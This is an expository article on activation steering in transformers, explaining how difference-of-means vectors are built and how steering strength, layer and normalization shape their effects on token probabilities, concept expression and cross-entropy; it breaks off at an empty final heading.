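# How Strength and Layer Change the Effect of Activation Steering in Transformers

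## What it means to add a vector to a transformer's activations

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or editing the prompt. An experimenter adds a fixed vector (a list of a thousand or more numbers) to the numbers the model has computed partway through a run, then lets the computation continue. A well-chosen vector shifts the output in a predictable direction. For example, the right vector makes GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, start writing about weddings in a story unrelated to them.

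Researchers steer models partly to control them, for example to make a chatbot refuse more or flatter less, and partly to learn how they work. If adding a direction reliably makes a model talk about weddings, that is evidence that the model itself uses the direction when it processes text about weddings. The experimenter chooses the vector, how much of it to add, and at which layer. The amount and the layer both strongly affect the result, and adding more does not reliably give a larger effect.

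### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2-XL, 32 in the smallest Llama 2 model). The vector at each token position, which changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back.

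Each layer makes two such additions. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, which is how "bride" can influence a prediction ten words on. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. With $h$ for the residual stream entering a layer, the two steps are

$h' = h + \mathrm{ATTN}(\mathrm{LN}(h))$, and then $h'' = h' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(h'))$.

LN is normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size before it enters attention or the feed-forward network, without changing the length of the vector in the stream. After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: $p_z = e^{y_z} / \sum_{z'} e^{y_{z'}}$. The model draws the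 next token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

Because each layer only adds to the activations, a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 10 is still one term of the sum at the last layer, whatever the layers in between add.

### Building the vector

Take weddings as the concept. The experimenter collects one set of texts about weddings and another set about other things, runs the model on both, and records the residual stream at one layer. Averaging over the first set gives $\mu_+$, averaging over the second gives $\mu_-$, and the steering vector is the difference of means, $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. Whatever the two sets have in common (English grammar, typical sentence length) cancels in the subtraction. What remains is, with luck, the direction in which wedding text differs from other text. Steering then means replacing the residual stream on a new prompt by

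$h + \alpha v$,

where $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ subtracts the vector and ought to push the text away from weddings.

The second set matters as much as the first, so a wedding vector made by subtracting funerals differs from one made by subtracting random web text. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) built vectors by contrasting 500 generated passages expressing a concept with either 500 expressing its opposite or 500 that the model produced from an empty prompt. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, then subtracted the average activation across all emotions from the average for each one. They still found traces of things unrelated to emotion in these vectors, so they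 removed the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral text vary most.

Activation steering has no obvious reason to work, since adding numbers to roughly chosen places in an ordinary program's memory produces garbage. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions in activation space, so that moving further along a particular direction corresponds to "more about weddings".

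In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors by running an optimization for each one. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) that subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another was enough, and named the technique activation addition. One of their vectors came from "I talk about weddings constantly" minus the same sentence with "do not" in it. Given the opening "I went up to my friend and said", the unsteered GPT-2-XL continued with an apology for being unable to help, while the steered model continued with "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season". Single pairs were unreliable. For example, "Love" minus "Hate" made the continuation of a hateful prompt affectionate, but "Love" minus a blank space left it as hateful as before.

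Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, A or B. One of the two letters matched the behaviour under study. The researchers took the difference in activations at that letter and averaged it over 290 to 1,000 pairs for each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. Averaging reduces the noise from individual pairs. The conference version gives the first author's name as Rimsky, so later citations of Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) refer to the same work.

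### Where in the text the vector goes

The residual stream is separate at each token position, and $h + \alpha v$ does not specify which positions to add the vector to. This choice varies in practice.

Turner and colleagues added their vector starting at the first token of the prompt. They found that later positions gave stronger steering, but that changing the last one reliably broke the syntax. Panickssery and colleagues steered every position after the user's prompt, including each token the model generated. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) steered every position. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered the whole input prompt and, in a separate run, only its last token. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which studied whether models can report on vectors added to their activations, steered from a chosen line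 break through the answer.

A vector can also be added to only a few tokens in a prompt. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and added an emotion vector only on the tokens naming certain activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities by an average of 212 points on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, while the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

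Adding the same vector at the same $\alpha$ is a much bigger intervention at 300 positions than at three. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that steering every position limits how strong the addition can be before the text deteriorates, and suggested that steering only a few well-chosen positions might allow a better trade-off.

### Three units of strength

Papers report strength in at least three different units, often without much emphasis on which.

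A raw coefficient multiplies a vector that the experimenter has first rescaled to a set length, usually 1. (Length here is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares.) When that length is 1, the coefficient equals the length of the added vector in the model's own activation units. When strength is given in multiples of the vector, $\alpha$ multiplies the difference of means without rescaling it first. When strength is given as a fraction of the residual norm, it is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at the same layer.

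Suppose the wedding vector has length 8 and the residual stream at the chosen layer has length 80. These are invented numbers, but they show what "strength 4" could mean:

| Unit | Length of the addition | Addition ÷ activation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient, vector rescaled to length 1 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Multiples of the vector | 32 | 0.4 |
| Fraction of the residual norm | 320 | 4 |

The smallest and largest of these differ by a factor of 80. The last column gives the relative norm, $\lVert \alpha v \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$, which is the closest thing to a common scale. Converting to it requires the lengths of the vector and the activations, and many papers report neither.

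Published steering strengths show the same spread. Taimeskhanov and colleagues plotted token probabilities up to $\alpha = 200$ with the unnormalized vector and up to $\alpha = 2000$ with the normalized one, and the curves have the same general shape. Sofroniew and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 times the average residual norm. Turner and colleagues added 10 times an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, which made GPT-2-XL abusive.

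The +10 used in the GPT-2 experiment was roughly twenty times as strong as the 0.5 used in the Claude experiment, but only because the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector happened to be about as long as the activations at its layer. At +10, the added vector was therefore nearly ten times their length. Turner and colleagues roughly estimate that about 90% of the input to the following layers at the steered positions then came from the vector and 10% from the prompt. If the original vector had been a tenth as long, the vector added at +10 would have been about as long as the activation itself. The comparison is still loose, because the GPT-2 experiment changed activations at a couple of positions in one layer, while the Claude experiment changed them at the words describing an activity in several layers.

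Even a properly converted strength does not have the same effect on every prompt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that contrastive activation addition does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present. For example, a prompt set in a bridal shop starts much further along the wedding direction than a prompt about tax returns. Adding the same $\alpha v$ moves both by the same amount, so they end up in different places.

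### What counts as an effect

Of the ways to measure a vector's effect, token probability takes the least computation, because the model doesn't have to write anything. The experimenter fixes a context and compares the probability of some next token with and without the vector. When Turner and colleagues ran a wedding vector over 500 web documents, the log-probability of "bride" rose by 1.62 on average, which is about a fivefold increase in probability. The largest average fall they listed was around 30%, for the token "Image". Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability of the answer letter that matches a behaviour. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, that probability in Llama 2 13B Chat was 0.57 unsteered, 0.83 at a multiplier of +1 and 0.45 at −1. The measure's weakness is that a token can become ten times as likely and still be too rare to appear in anything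 the model writes.

Researchers measure judged concept expression by having the model write text and asking a judge, usually another language model, whether the concept is present. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers on a ten-point scale. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B for a yes or no on 32 completions of each of 12 prompts, at every strength. They told the judge that any word linked to the concept was enough, even if the sentence made no sense, so "wedding wedding wedding" would count as expressing the concept of a wedding.

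To catch such cases, a judge model or human readers give the text a separate coherence rating for whether it is readable and to the point. Panickssery and colleagues restricted their multipliers after both GPT-4 and human readers found that larger ones made the writing worse. Turner and colleagues instead used a disfluency score, which measures how improbable the steered text is under a different language model. When they steered OPT, an open model from Meta, to continue positive film reviews negatively, the success rate rose from 0.18 to 0.43 and the disfluency score rose from about 9 to 24.

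Cross-entropy needs no generated text either. It is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually come next in ordinary writing, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. With their wedding vector, Turner and colleagues found that perplexity fell to 0.875 of its unsteered value on wedding-related sentences, but only to 0.994 on the rest. A steered model can therefore score better just because the test text shares the vector's topic, so large and varied samples are preferable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a million tokens of web text.

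Benchmark accuracy shows whether a steered model can still do other things. The usual benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues took ten questions per subject, cut each to two options, and recorded the probability the model gave to the right one. It was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, across all seven behaviours, and they concluded that steering did little harm. That seems a bit generous, because guessing between two options gives 0.5. A fall from 0.63 to 0.57 therefore loses nearly half of the model's margin over chance, even with multipliers of only 1 and −1.

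### Strength and layer

Once experimenters have chosen a vector, a set of positions and a measure, they can still vary the strength and the layer, but they have often set one of these by convention. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, tried to shift how models answer a questionnaire about moral values. They chose a strength of 5, in multiples of the vector, after a sweep on one model, and added the vector at layer 15 in every model. Their models have between 28 and 42 layers, so layer 15 was between 36% and 54% of the way through. With a vector for loyalty against betrayal, two Qwen models gave almost identical scores on all five moral foundations, within 0.13 of each other on a scale from 6 to 36. Gemma 4 kept some of the differences between its scores. The cause could be the strength, the depth or the single pair of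 prompts used to make the vector, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Sweeping the layer and then the strength does not fully solve this. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer at a constant multiplier, picked the best, and only then tried other multipliers there. They acknowledge that the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so different layers may need different magnitudes. A layer that looks weak at one multiplier might therefore do well at another. This leaves two interdependent questions: how the effect changes with strength at a fixed layer, and how that whole curve changes as the injection moves from early layers to late ones.

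## Why a token's probability rises and then falls as strength grows

When a wedding vector is added at a fixed layer with increasing strength, the probability of a next token such as "dress" usually climbs to a peak and then drops, sometimes almost to nothing, although the vector still points towards weddings. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explained this in a 2026 ICML paper with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Steering boosts some wedding words more than others, and because all token probabilities sum to 1, the words it boosts most eventually gain probability as the others lose it.

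### A transformer reduced to one matrix

The simplified model, called the unconstrained features model, has no attention, feed-forward networks or normalization. Each context $c_j$ (the text before the token to predict) has its own vector $h_j$, which training can set freely. A matrix $W$ turns that vector into logits, $f(c_j) = W h_j$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The justification for leaving out the rest of the transformer is that large models can fit almost any next-token probabilities, so one can study the vectors they produce without modeling how they compute them.

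The training data is also simplified. The vocabulary is split into concepts, which are non-overlapping sets of tokens of equal size. The paper's running example has nine tokens in three concepts: three lowercase letters, three uppercase letters and three Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token may come from another. Token $z$ follows every context of its own concept with probability $a_z$, and every other context with a lower probability $b_z$. For example, "c" is more likely after "aab" than after "ABB".

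The remaining assumption is that training is perfect, so the model's probabilities exactly match those in the data. This is realistic for toy data, on which Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a model to a loss of 1.3318, when the lowest possible loss was 1.3317. It is a much stronger assumption for a language model trained on web text, and one of the theorems depends on it heavily.

The steering vector is the usual difference of means, taken over a set $P$ of $q$ contexts that express the target concept and a set $N$ of $q$ contexts that don't. The theory then needs one number per token:

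$M(z) = \frac{1}{q} \log \frac{\prod_{i \in P} p(z \mid c_i)}{\prod_{i \in N} p(z \mid c_i)}$.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call $M$ the log-odds of $z$. It is the token's average log-probability in the positive contexts minus its average in the negative ones. If $M$ is 2 for "bride", then "bride" is typically $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely in wedding contexts as in the others. Under the assumptions above, $M$ is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

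### Each token's peak

Adding $\alpha v$ to $h_j$ adds $\alpha W v$ to the logits, because the model is linear up to the softmax. $Wv$ is the average of the logits over $P$ minus their average over $N$. A perfectly trained model's logits equal the log-probabilities in the data, apart from a constant that softmax ignores, so the shift in the logit of $z$ is simply $\alpha M(z)$. The steered probability is therefore

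$p_\alpha(z) = \dfrac{p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$.

The logit of "dress" rises in a straight line for as long as $\alpha$ rises. Its probability also depends on the denominator, which contains every other token. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$\dfrac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[M]$,

where $\mathbb{E}_\alpha[M]$ is the average of $M$ over the vocabulary, weighted by the current steered probabilities. A token gains probability while its $M$ is above the average and loses it once its $M$ is below.

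The average itself moves, because steering shifts probability towards tokens with high $M$. Its derivative turns out to be a variance,

$\dfrac{d}{d\alpha} \mathbb{E}_\alpha[M] = \mathrm{Var}_\alpha(M)$,

which is positive unless all tokens have the same $M$. As $\alpha$ runs from very negative to very positive, the average climbs from the smallest $M$ in the vocabulary to the largest and passes every value in between exactly once. Each token peaks at the moment the average passes its own $M$. The exceptions are the tokens with the very largest $M$, which keep rising, and those with the very smallest, which keep falling.

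An example with three tokens shows the rise and fall. Suppose the candidates are "the", "dress" and "bride", with starting probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and $M$ values of 0, 1 and 2. These numbers are invented, and strength is measured in multiples of the vector.

| $\alpha$ | Average $M$ | "the" | "dress" | "bride" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
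| 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The probability of "dress" peaks when the average reaches 1, which happens when "the" and "bride" are equally likely. That requires $0.90 = 0.01 e^{2\alpha}$, so $\alpha = \ln(90)/2$, about 2.25. Below that strength, "dress" gains probability from "the" faster than it loses it to "bride". Above it, "dress" loses more than it gains, because the vector still raises its logit but raises the logit of "bride" more.

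The peak depends on the prompt as well as the vector. If the text is already about weddings and the three tokens start at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the average of $M$ is 1.1 before any steering, and the probability of "dress" falls as soon as $\alpha$ rises above zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for one version of their dataset, that target tokens peak at positive strengths when the context belongs to another concept and contexts rarely switch concept. They cite this dependence on context as a reason to set $\alpha$ separately for each prompt.

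Tokens with higher $M$ peak at higher strengths, so tokens outside the target concept start losing probability while target tokens are still gaining it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this leaves a "sweet spot" of strengths, where the target words are favoured but probability is not yet concentrated on a handful of tokens. The theory gives no universal value for this range, because only the product $\alpha M(z)$ matters. Doubling the vector's length doubles every $M$ and halves every peak strength. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a model with built-in concept directions, where the same strength moves the logits more for some concepts than for others. It solves this by setting the strength for each concept so that the largest shift in any token's logit equals a fixed target.

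The single peak requires only that the logits be linear in $\alpha$, regardless of what the concepts look like or how well the model has learned its data. The argument uses perfect training to relate $M$ to word frequencies in the data, and disjoint concepts to show that the off-target tokens peak first. When the vector is added at a middle layer, linearity is the assumption a real transformer most clearly violates, because attention, feed-forward networks and normalization all come afterwards.

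### The probability of a whole concept

The total probability of wedding words doesn't decline, even though the probability of most individual wedding words eventually does. In the table, the combined probability of "dress" and "bride" rises from 0.10 to 0.26, 0.66, 0.87 and 0.996.

Write $F(\alpha)$ for the total probability of a concept, $\mu_{\text{in}}$ for the average of $M$ over its tokens and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ for the average over all other tokens, both weighted by the steered probabilities. Summing the token slopes gives

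$\dfrac{dF}{d\alpha} = F(1-F)\,(\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}})$.

If the gap between the two averages were constant, the solution would be an S-shaped logistic curve. Because the gap varies with $\alpha$, the solution is a logistic curve on a stretched axis. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write it with a hyperbolic tangent, which is a rescaled logistic function.

Any smooth rise from 0 to 1 is a stretched S-curve for some stretching, so that shape alone is a weak prediction. The theorem is stronger because it also limits the gap. For the target concept, the gap is at least the lowest $M$ inside the concept minus the highest $M$ outside it, which is a positive number, and at most the full range of $M$. Therefore $\log(F/(1-F))$ must rise at a rate between two fixed positive bounds (1 and 2 in the wedding example), and a plateau halfway up or a reversal would contradict the theory.

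The theorem covers two cases for concepts other than the target. If all of a concept's tokens have $M$ no higher than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability falls across the whole range of strengths. If none of its tokens has the highest or lowest $M$ in the vocabulary, its probability peaks at some intermediate strength and goes to zero at both extremes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write at one point that such a concept returns to its unsteered probability, but their limit formula and proof give a limit of zero.

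In the nine-letter example, suppose each context is followed by a letter from its own concept 90% of the time and from each of the other two concepts 5% of the time. An uppercase context is then steered towards lowercase, with a vector built from lowercase contexts minus uppercase ones. The Greek letters, which have $M = 0$, start at 5% and rise to 10.5% at $\alpha = 0.5$, then fall to 5% at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.3% at $\alpha = 2$. They return to exactly 5% at $\alpha = 1$ because adding one full difference of means turns the uppercase prediction into the lowercase prediction, in which Greek letters also have a 5% chance. Any strength above 1 extrapolates beyond every context in the training data.

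Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derive the same S-curve from Bayesian reasoning in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat steering as a change in how strongly the model expects a concept before it sees any evidence, and examples in the prompt as the evidence. Both add to the concept's log-odds, so its probability is a sigmoid function of steering strength. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by measuring whether the model would endorse statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. Across five such personas, their formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

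The agreement held only for strengths between −3 and 3 times the vector for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 times for the other two. Outside those ranges the response was no longer monotonic, and steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini. The measure also favored a sigmoid because it compared only "Yes" and "No". With two candidates, one has the highest $M$ and the other the lowest, so neither token's probability can peak at an intermediate strength.

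*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), which steers a model's representation of near and distant time, fitted logistic curves to the response across several models and layers. The curves differed in the steering strength needed to shift the response and in how sharply it shifted, but they levelled off near a probability of one in both conditions tested.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven models. The smallest was a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves, and the largest was Qwen 3 8B. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used twelve concepts, including character traits such as evil, joy and sycophancy, and topics such as maths and medicine.

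Taimeskhanov and colleagues took the eight most likely next tokens at $\alpha = 200$, where $\alpha$ multiplies the steering vector, and traced each one's probability back to $\alpha = 0$. Most had peaked before $\alpha = 200$ and a few were still rising there, much as the theorem predicts. This is a fairly demanding test for peaks, because tokens that are still likely at $\alpha = 200$ ought to be the last to decline. Their plots for "evil" cover three models, with the vector added at layer 5 of 12 in GPT-2, layer 14 of 26 in Gemma 3 1B and layer 23 of 36 in Qwen 3 8B. The pattern held when they rescaled the vectors, steered only the last token of the prompt, or built the vectors from only ten passages on each side.

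The top tokens were mostly related to the concept. Steering towards joy raised "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and steering towards maths raised "algebra" and "Pythagorean". The link was less clear for lying, where the top tokens included "thieves", "truth" and "spiritual". Tokens also peaked at strongly negative $\alpha$, but none of the top ones there were related to the concept.

The theory also makes a more specific prediction, that the tokens with the largest $M$ dominate at high strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this at the final layer but not, in general, at intermediate layers. This is roughly what one would expect if the theory describes the last step of a transformer, where little besides a matrix multiplication remains, but captures only the shape of the response at earlier layers. Competition under softmax is enough to produce a peak, but predicting which token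 will dominate requires knowing what the remaining layers do to the vector.

The results for whole concepts were more mixed. Curves based on a judge model's assessments of generated text were mostly sigmoidal. In the appendix, Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the prediction partially verified, "more often true than false". Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and early layers were erratic.

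Some of the failures occurred because, for certain layers and concepts, a hyphen or full stop became the most likely next token over a range of strengths. The model then produced degenerate text instead of evil or joyful text. This can't happen in the simplified theory, where every token outside the target concept has an $M$ of zero or less. In real text, punctuation belongs to no concept, and its frequency varies with style. The positive passages in these experiments were strings of short first-person sentences with many full stops, so the vectors may well have encoded "short sentences" along with "evil".

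Another failure appeared when Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil at layer 12 of 26. The judged concept probability rose early, fell, and then rose again. The early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge model had counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of gloomy text that should not count, removed most of it. Changing a measure after its results contradict the theory deserves some suspicion, but the word "sad" doesn't express evil, and the token theorem would lead us to expect the dip. Words loosely related to evil have a moderate $M$, so their probabilities peak early and then fall as the probability of "murderous" rises. Three instruction-tuned judges gave similar curves, but a small base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gave unreliable ones.

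### Does steering always make a model worse?

The third theorem concerns cross-entropy on the training data. For small $\alpha$ the increase is

$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \dfrac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j \mathrm{Var}_j(M)$,

where $\pi_j$ is how often context $c_j$ occurs and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the unsteered predictions in that context. There is no term in $\alpha$ alone, so the curve is flat at zero and bends upwards on both sides. Steering costs most in contexts where the plausible next tokens differ a lot in $M$. If every plausible token has the same $M$, the vector shifts all their logits equally and the predictions barely change.

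In the wedding example the variance is about 0.12, so the formula gives an increase of 0.015 at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the exact figure is 0.018. At $\alpha = 5$ it gives 1.5, but the exact figure is 4.9, so the quadratic is useful only near $\alpha = 0$.

This explains why von Rütte and colleagues found, in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024), that the effect of steering grew in proportion to strength while perplexity grew exponentially with the square of strength. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so this is the same quadratic growth in cross-entropy. The proportional effect is also consistent with an S-curve, which is roughly straight in its middle. They fitted the perplexity curve only to points with perplexity below 2,000, which excluded the region where the text had become incoherent.

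On web text, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted U-shape around zero strength in every model. At large strengths the increase levelled off, as expected from normalization but not from the simplified model. Accuracy on the MMLU exam also fell as they steered harder towards evil, and they conclude that steering always hurts global performance.

Under perfect training, the model's probabilities match the data and its cross-entropy is as low as possible, so steering raises it, as would any other change to its predictions. Without perfect training, the formula for cross-entropy gains a term proportional to $\alpha$. Its coefficient is the average of $M$ under the model's predictions minus the average of $M$ in the actual text. If the text contains more high-$M$ words than the model predicts, the coefficient is negative and a little steering lowers the cross-entropy. The U-shaped curves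 on web text suggest that this term is small for the models and concepts tested, which is good evidence that the theorem holds approximately for broad samples of text.

On a narrower sample of text, a steering vector could improve even a perfectly trained model's predictions. GPT-2-XL, for example, predicted wedding-related sentences better under a wedding vector. Turner and colleagues counted a document as wedding-related if a word such as "bride" or "honeymoon" appeared anywhere in it, including after the point where the model was predicting. Text chosen this way is more likely to contain wedding words later on, and the vector gives the model that information.

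Most people want something other than low cross-entropy on web text from a model. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) steered a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that tends to second-guess itself. Their vector was the difference between activations at the start of paragraphs where the model reconsiders ("wait", "alternatively") and paragraphs where it continues the calculation. They rescaled it to length 1 and subtracted it with a raw coefficient of 100 at layer 20 of 28. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, rose from 0.608 to 0.734. It reached 0.784 after they removed traces of the specific questions from the vector and kept only the paragraph openings where the model reliably reconsidered again when restarted from the same point.

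With a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, they also swept the strength of the simpler vector.

| Raw coefficient | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| −100 | 0.426 |
| −50 | 0.348 |
| −20 | 0.258 |
| 0 | 0.182 |
| +20 | 0.126 |
| +50 | 0.070 |
| +70 | 0.038 |

The best result is at the edge of the range, far from zero. Part of the gain must come from the token limit, since shorter answers are more likely to finish within it. Without steering, the same model scored 0.182 with 1,024 tokens and 0.608 with 4,096. At 4,096 tokens, steering improved the score and cut the average length from 1,547 words to 1,008, so the limit may still have played a role. Even so, better scores with shorter answers are an improvement for anyone paying for the tokens.

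*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.2 1B improved its accuracy on a commonsense quiz and on school maths problems across a broad range of strengths. On the method's own scale of 0 to 0.5, accuracy began to fall at 0.5.

In both cases the vector targets a habit that was lowering the model's score. There is no such reason to expect a vector for evil or weddings to improve exam results. *Why Steering Works* (2026) compares several methods of control and finds that stronger control consistently makes the target concept more likely but reduces coherent, task-valid text. When the task rewards the behaviour the vector promotes, accuracy falls only once this loss outweighs the direct gain. In the maths sweep, that had not happened even at a coefficient of −100.

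## How normalization turns a longer vector into a smaller change of angle

The softmax account of steering treats the logits as a straight-line function of $\alpha$, so they keep changing for as long as the strength grows. In a real transformer they level off, because of the normalization before attention, the feed-forward networks and the logits. Most current models use RMSNorm,

$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\dfrac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} \odot g$,

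where $d$ is the number of entries in $h$, and $g$ holds one learned scaling factor for each entry. Doubling $h$ doubles its length as well, so $\mathrm{LN}(h)$ stays the same. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the entries first.

A layer's output therefore depends on the direction of the activation and hardly at all on its length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), which studies unusually large activation values, notes that a single value can grow very large without much changing what the next layer computes. But the stream itself isn't normalized, so the same layer output turns a long activation less than a short one.

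Adding a steering vector changes the activation's direction, which changes what later layers compute. It also usually lengthens the activation, so the outputs those layers add change its direction less.

### The angle of an addition

Adding a perpendicular steering vector of length $a$ to an activation of length 100 makes a right triangle, so the activation turns by $\arctan(a/100)$ and its new length is $\sqrt{100^2 + a^2}$. The perpendicular case is a reasonable starting point because two unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The last column of the table shows how far a later layer could turn the steered activation with a perpendicular update of length 10.

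| Length added | Turn | New length | Turn from a later update of length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 100 | 5.7° |
| 50 | 26.6° | 112 | 5.1° |
| 100 | 45° | 141 | 4.0° |
| 300 | 71.6° | 316 | 1.8° |
| 1,000 | 84.3° | 1,005 | 0.6° |

The first 100 units turn the activation by 45°, and the next 200 turn it by only another 26.6°. No added vector, however long, turns it by a full 90°. As the added vector gets longer, the later layer loses most of its influence.

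When the activation and the vector aren't perpendicular, the limit is the angle between them at the start. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, work out the general case. With $\hat{v}$ for the vector rescaled to length 1, $\alpha$ for a raw coefficient and $h_\perp$ for the part of $h$ perpendicular to $\hat{v}$, the angle still left between activation and vector is

$\theta(\alpha) = \arctan \dfrac{\lVert h_\perp \rVert}{h \cdot \hat{v} + \alpha}$,

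plus 180° if the denominator is negative. An activation that starts 60° from the wedding vector can turn by at most 60°, and one that starts 120° away can turn by almost 120°.

In the second case, each small increase in the steering vector's length turns the activation more than the last until the activation is perpendicular to the steering vector, and less after that. If the activation has length 100, adding a steering vector of length 50 turns it by 30° and shortens it to 87, because part of the added vector cancels part of the activation. Adding another 50 turns it by another 30° and brings its length back to 100.

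### One coefficient at different depths

Adding a vector of length 20 to a perpendicular activation of length 20 turns the activation by 45°. If the activation has length 100, the same vector turns it by 11.3°, and turning it by 45° requires a vector of length 100. This matters when comparing layers because activations in most transformers get longer with depth.

By 2023, researchers had found that the norm of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially across layers in a range of models. In GPT-2-XL it rises by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. One explanation is that a layer can't easily delete an old feature, because normalization removes the information about length that it would need to subtract the feature exactly. It could instead write new features at a slightly greater length, so that they outweigh the old ones. In some Pythia and GPT-Neo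 models, however, the norm falls in later layers.

Newer measurements show that growth varies widely between models. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, found that across the layers they analysed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3 8B and 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models represent arithmetic, reports that the norm grew over five measured layers by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama.

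The same measurements show why a raw coefficient doesn't transfer between models. At each of the five layers, the average activation norm in GPT-J and Pythia was between 4.8 and 20.1 times the norm in Llama. A vector long enough to turn a Llama activation by 45° when added perpendicular to it would turn a GPT-J or Pythia activation by about 3° to 12°.

This growth occurs because most transformers add each layer's output to the residual stream, and a designer can remove it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the residual stream by the square root of the number of attention and feed-forward steps accumulated so far. If those steps produce outputs of equal size in unrelated directions, the norm stays about constant. A steering vector injected into such a model would shrink along with everything already in the stream, so its share of the activation would still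 fall.

Growing norms also weaken the effect of later layers when there is no steering. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that deep layers contribute little because they would need ever larger outputs to turn the activation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle and stays small until the last few layers. A vector injected after the midpoint is therefore followed mostly by small updates, which is one reason to expect the results of layer sweeps to change there.

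Norms also vary between token positions at the same layer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured this variation three quarters of the way through seven models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the standard deviation of the norm was 12.5% of its mean across generated tokens but 140% across prompt tokens. Much of the difference comes from the first token, whose activation is far longer than the rest in Llama and Qwen models. A coefficient that turns most of a prompt's activations by 45° may barely turn the first token's activation.

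### The output at very large strength

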